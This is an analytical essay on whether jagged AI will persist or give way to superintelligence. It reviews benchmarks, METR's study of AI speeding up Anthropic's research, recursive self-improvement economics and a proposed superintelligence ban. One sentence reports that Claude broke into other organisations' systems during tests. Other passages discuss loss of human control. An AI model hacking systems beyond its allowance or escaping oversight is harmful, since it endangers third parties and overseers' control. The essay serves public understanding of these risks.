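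One Useful Thing also argues that every leap so far has left new gaps where people are needed. Results on Chollet's ARC-AGI tests fit this pattern. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the best systems scored 0% to 2% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the model scored 90.4% on that version but only 30.2% on the third. Astra has nearly mastered the third version but still counts objects in pictures less accurately than people do.

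But people who design tests look for tasks that models fail, so a low first score is almost guaranteed. It shows that at least one gap remains, but very little about how many others there are or whether they matter. How long each test stays difficult is more informative. The first version of ARC-AGI stayed difficult for about five years, the second for about 16 months and the third for six months. These are only three tests, and their format changed, but the trend suggests that models now close this kind of gap much faster than they used to.

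A fixed set of ordinary work is a better guide, provided nobody chose the tasks because models failed at them. The freelance projects come close, since clients had already paid people to do them. The steep rise in completed projects means that models are overcoming obstacles to this kind of work much faster than new ones are appearing.

Some gaps that look new are old ones that nobody could observe before. If a model can't finish the first level of a game, nobody can see whether it would carry a wrong theory into the second. Likewise, nobody could test how well an agent handles a week of research until agents could work for a week. As people give models longer jobs, they will probably keep discovering such weaknesses, even if the models get no worse at anything.

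Alberto asks whether the fourth version of ARC-AGI, which the foundation is preparing, will send scores back to nearly zero. It probably could, because the designers can throw out any game that current models solve. It would be useful to know how many games they have to throw out to assemble a test.

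## A lasting condition or a transition?

Models are closing many of their gaps quickly, but we can't tell from that where the process ends. Uneven AI could last, as calculators have, or it could be a stage on the way to general superintelligence.

Uneven AI is stable if nothing in the technology or the market pushes it towards general superintelligence. It is also stable if something outside, such as a law, holds it back, but only for as long as that restraint lasts. If it is drifting towards general superintelligence, it isn't stable, even if the change is too slow to notice.

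A slow transition is easy to mistake for stability. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay, predicts a messy period of years or even decades in which AI is only modestly better than people at most useful work. Research needs hardware and data as well as intelligence. A million copies of Einstein on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

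If AI keeps trailing people at the same tasks, people can rely on those weaknesses for protection indefinitely. If it is slowly catching up, they need to replace each protection before the weakness it depends on disappears, and they may not know how long they have.

### The argument for a transition

The argument that uneven AI will turn into general superintelligence has five premises:

1. AI research is among the tasks AI does well.
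2. Strength in AI research speeds up the closing of other gaps.
3. Firms have reason to close those gaps.
4. No scarce input, such as computing power, data or physical experiments, stops the process.
5. Nobody forbids it.

If all five are true, AI helps build better AI, which then helps more in building the next version. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought it strikingly plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that superintelligence might follow soon after. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company automates programming early in 2027, then the rest of AI research, and has superintelligence by the end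 of that year.

Both forecasts put the decisive events in 2027, so neither has failed yet. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. The comparison is rough because *AI 2027* tracks the speed of research on algorithms, while METR measured how fast benchmark scores were rising.

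Kokotajlo's own assumptions now point to a later date for superintelligence than the scenario's. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran his group's forecasting model with his August 2026 assumptions and got a median date of mid-2030. The scenario was one plausible course of events, not a median forecast, so he hasn't necessarily pushed his forecast back. But the later date does mean that the scenario's early events can happen on schedule without the last ones doing so.

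Aschenbrenner's dates have held up better than his account of progress. Toner criticises his chart, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 a primary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. In one of her examples, models answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice, so no single level of schooling describes them.

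The premise about firms' motives is the easiest to defend. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. Companies growing that fast have a strong reason to fix whatever is losing them customers, but much less reason to fix weaknesses customers don't notice.

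### How good is AI at AI research?

Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure this skill, which they call experimental taste. A researcher with good taste reaches a given result with fewer wasted experiments, and so with less computing time.

TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks, which the researchers keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published one similar task that they didn't use. In that task, the solver gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, full of menus, spam and cookie notices, and has to pick 500 million of them. A small model then trains on the selection, and the solver's score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in all nine languages.

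The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, within 120 hours overall. For the human baseline, 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the researchers kept the best attempt.

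A model's score is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a result, divided by the time the model needed to reach it, so a score of 2 means the model needed half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, they doubled every 14 months.

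Progress looks slower when measured by the quality of the result after all 40 hours. That quality has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. A model can match the expert's best result in half the time and then struggle to improve on it.

The models also have gaps within research. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score changed when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for an improvement. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, but a drop like this would matter because real research rarely comes with a clear score.

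They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for novelty and found only components that had already been published. The same was true of the human experts' submissions.

TasteVal supplies the problem to solve, but researchers also have to choose one. For a test called TASTE, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge 92 pairs of research proposals. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with their choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits Epoch's finding that models are poor at picking out what matters in their results.

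AI is already very good at running a well-defined investigation but noticeably worse at deciding what to investigate. The first premise is therefore true of part of AI research, which may be enough to speed up the whole field.

### Inside one company

METR's report is the best evidence of what happens when a company uses such models every day. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain.

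Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, but it could be compatible with a doubling overall. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half.

The size of the acceleration is open to doubt. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The index also measures tasks that are easy to grade, where models improve fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

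People are still in charge of AI research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that development could accelerate further by default.

### Does the loop keep itself going?

An acceleration can run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what it would take for one to continue without more people or chips. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. A 1% rise in efficiency affects the rate of further improvements in two ways, and the total effect is

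*a* + *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the direct effect, in per cent, of having better algorithms to build on. It is usually below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The rest is the effect of using more capable AI to do research. A 1% rise in efficiency makes models *b*% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvements by *c*%.

Progress keeps accelerating only if the total is above 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, the total is 0.9, so each 1% gain in efficiency brings only 0.9% more improvements, and the growth rate gradually falls. If *c* rises to 1.2 because models become more useful in research, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

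Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on what engineers reported about their own work after coding agents arrived, the actual figure was around 9%. AI was therefore speeding up research, but not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, though the effect seemed to be getting stronger.

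That estimate left out experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn added it and found that in a fully automated laboratory, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. When they put their results into Kokotajlo's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations because they depend on progress on eight small tasks carrying over to research on thousands of chips.

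The calculation is also very sensitive to how much of the research people still do. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A model that can do everything in AI research except choose good problems might therefore speed up the research a great deal without setting off an explosion.

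Computing power could also limit how fast AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Better AI would ease the shortage if skilled researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Otherwise, even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips. An attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing power was inconclusive. Rising revenue also pays for more chips, which loosens this limit as long as customers and investors keep paying.

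METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident in its conclusion. The evidence therefore supports the fourth premise somewhat over the next year and much less over a decade.

### Faster research, same gaps

The second premise is weaker than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could keep getting better at optimising code and other tasks that a computer can grade, while improving slowly at tasks for which there is little data. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting progress "exceptionally jagged".

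Faster AI research might produce a model that can learn in a day to run a university's finances, but only if the model can find out the university's unwritten rules. An AI laboratory can't discover those rules by running more experiments on its own chips.

Even the narrow acceleration could come in spurts. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no amount of intelligence can more than double its speed. AI might quickly exhaust several such improvements and then slow down until it gets better at harder kinds of research.

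Uneven AI may not last. Faster progress in a narrow area could eventually produce learning methods that need far less data, and these would help with almost everything. But one can accept that AI is speeding up AI research and still expect large gaps to remain for many years.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the transition argument focuses on the wrong part of technological change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate three stages, each with its own limits on speed: inventing methods such as language models, turning those methods into products, and getting people and organisations to use the products well.

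Electricity shows how the need to reorganize work can limit adoption. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, economists could still see little effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors alone. They also had to rearrange the building around the production line, hire differently and give workers more freedom, and they learned how only by trial and error.

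Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took over two decades because a car can't safely learn by crashing. In hospitals, a program from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis missed two thirds of cases after doing well in internal tests. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

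Adoption figures can also overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor say these limits would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. A superhuman chemist would still have to test drugs on patients, and a superhuman economist would still have to try out policies on a country. They also expect people to move to work that AI can't yet do. Once a machine does a task, the task becomes cheap, and the remaining tasks make up more of what people pay for. On this view, what counts as "AI that can do every valuable task" keeps changing as machines take over tasks.

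They think engineers and institutions can control AI through ordinary work, without a technical breakthrough or drastic laws. People and organisations would keep control of advanced AI, and more and more human work would consist of directing and checking it. They expect regulators to add safeguards as each dangerous use appears, as happened with stock markets after the flash crash. They favour preparing society to withstand accidents and attacks, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

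Waymo's two decades of work, its trouble with closed lanes, and the Danish study that found no effect of chatbots on earnings all fit their account well. Their essay also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The contests of summer 2026 haven't refuted this prediction, but it looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, because the best AI systems are about level with professional forecasters.

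The speed limits are much weaker inside an AI company. Its work is already on computers, its staff want to use the latest model, and it doesn't need a regulator's permission to let that model run an experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI research is accelerating, because they think benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. But some recent dangers arose before a model reached any customer. Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and unreleased models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. A hospital can be open to AI-enabled attacks years before it adopts AI itself.

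Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that uneven AI is permanent. They say AI progress may continue past the world they describe, and that they don't know what comes after it. By the definition above, they forecast a long period of human control but don't argue for stability.

### Uneven and disruptive

Toner thinks AI may eventually become better than people at most or all things, and may be very disruptive long before then, while it is still uneven. She rejects the common assumption that life will stay much the same if AI stays uneven.

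She compares the change to a box of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. It is easy to predict that the temperature will eventually even out. Before it does, the fluid swirls, with very hot and very cold patches next to each other, and the average temperature has little bearing on a molecule in the middle. Similarly, forecasters who look only at the end point may miss most of what people live through.

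Toner therefore asks in what order abilities arrive, how long passes between them and how much people can use each one. Some can be used 100,000 times over as soon as they work, while others remain hard to use even once. Suppose AI gets very good at finding flaws in software two years before it gets good at repairing them without breaking anything. Attackers would have a dangerous advantage for those two years, even if the two abilities ended up equal. If repair had come first, the same final system would have arrived safely.

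She disagrees with people who expect the gaps to vanish once AI can act as a "drop-in" remote worker or automate its own research, though she allows that they may be right. Ethan Mollick took a similar view in November 2026, rating Claude Fable 5.2 very highly but still calling it jagged.

This position fits the evidence of 2026 better than the view that AI is climbing smoothly or the view that it is a slow, ordinary technology. Mathematics and computer security changed within months, while most hospitals and universities did not. But it is the hardest of the three views to disprove, since almost any mixture of successes and failures fits it. It would be more useful if its supporters named specific gaps they expect to last for, say, five years.

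### Holding the marble

AI could also stay uneven because people decide to stop there. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, signed it. The ban would not cover narrower AI, so the statement's supporters could still develop AI for medicine or science.

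Unlike a statement, a law has to define exactly where superintelligence begins. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before releasing such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

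The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The accompanying press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both also include any system able to disempower humanity.

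The summary's wording would arguably cover GPT-6 Astra, which matches people at a broad range of tasks despite its trouble with counting. How the press release's wording applies depends on how a court divides human ability into domains. Current models do well if algebra, geometry and programming count as three domains and everything involving other people counts as one, but badly if nursing, teaching and negotiating each count separately. Neither wording specifies which people to compare a system with, and a system can exceed the average adult in most domains while trailing experts in nearly all of them.

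### The precursor traits

The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

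This part of the bill can outlaw a system because of a single ability, even if the system isn't general. A system that was excellent at AI research and hopeless at everything else would be illegal. That makes sense if the transition argument is right, because AI research is the ability that could close the other gaps.

It also creates the critics' main objection. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors said in September that existing models can hack into computers and automate research. By their own account, then, the bill would outlaw products already on sale. The criminal penalties would also apply to people who break the law recklessly, not only to those who do so intentionally. Sam Raus objects to the whole approach in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that superintelligence has no technical or legal definition, so a ban would stop all improvement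 in AI, and that China would carry on. He would instead enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft when people use AI to commit these crimes.

Supporters see the abilities of existing models as the reason for the bill. Some of them work at AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Sanders told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be asleep at the wheel, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The natural reply to Raus is that punishing a crime after it happens works for fraud, but there may be no second chance if the harm is the loss of human control.

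The bill partly addresses existing products. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company could presumably keep selling a model that had lost the banned trait. But these abilities are technically hard to remove. Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill from its model had only a small effect. Skill at AI research may be even harder to remove because it consists largely of programming, mathematics and careful reading, and a bank that wants a model to repair its software needs most of the same abilities.

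### Banning an activity

A law could avoid this problem by regulating what people do with a model. A bank could use the model to fix software, but an AI company couldn't use it to build a successor. Casar moved in this direction in November, when he called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement a priority for the new Congress and suggested that some Republicans might support it.

It is then hard to decide how much AI help is too much. Common Dreams describes recursive self-improvement as models building better versions of themselves "without human input". A ban on that would not affect Anthropic's current research, because people still direct it, even though it appears to have doubled the pace of progress. A ban on anything that "greatly accelerates" research might cover every programmer at an AI company who uses a coding assistant. Legislators would have to set a limit between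 the two, and companies could comply by keeping a person nominally in charge.

Laws often set limits at points where nothing abrupt happens. A car doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 70 miles an hour, but a speed limit still works because police can measure speed. The computing power used to train a model can also be measured, and Aguirre's proposals rely on this to limit it. The limit would be set well below the point of danger, without trying to identify that point exactly, so it would also block some useful and harmless systems.

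Such a limit would need regular tightening. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level of ability that requires the legal maximum today would require 1/243 of it in five years. A government could lower the limit every year or also restrict research on algorithms, but such research is much harder to observe than a building full of chips.

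Governments have shown little sign yet of doing either. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations the day before it was introduced that America would "only encourage superintelligence". Among companies, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. At the time, METR was inside Anthropic measuring how much faster its models were improving.
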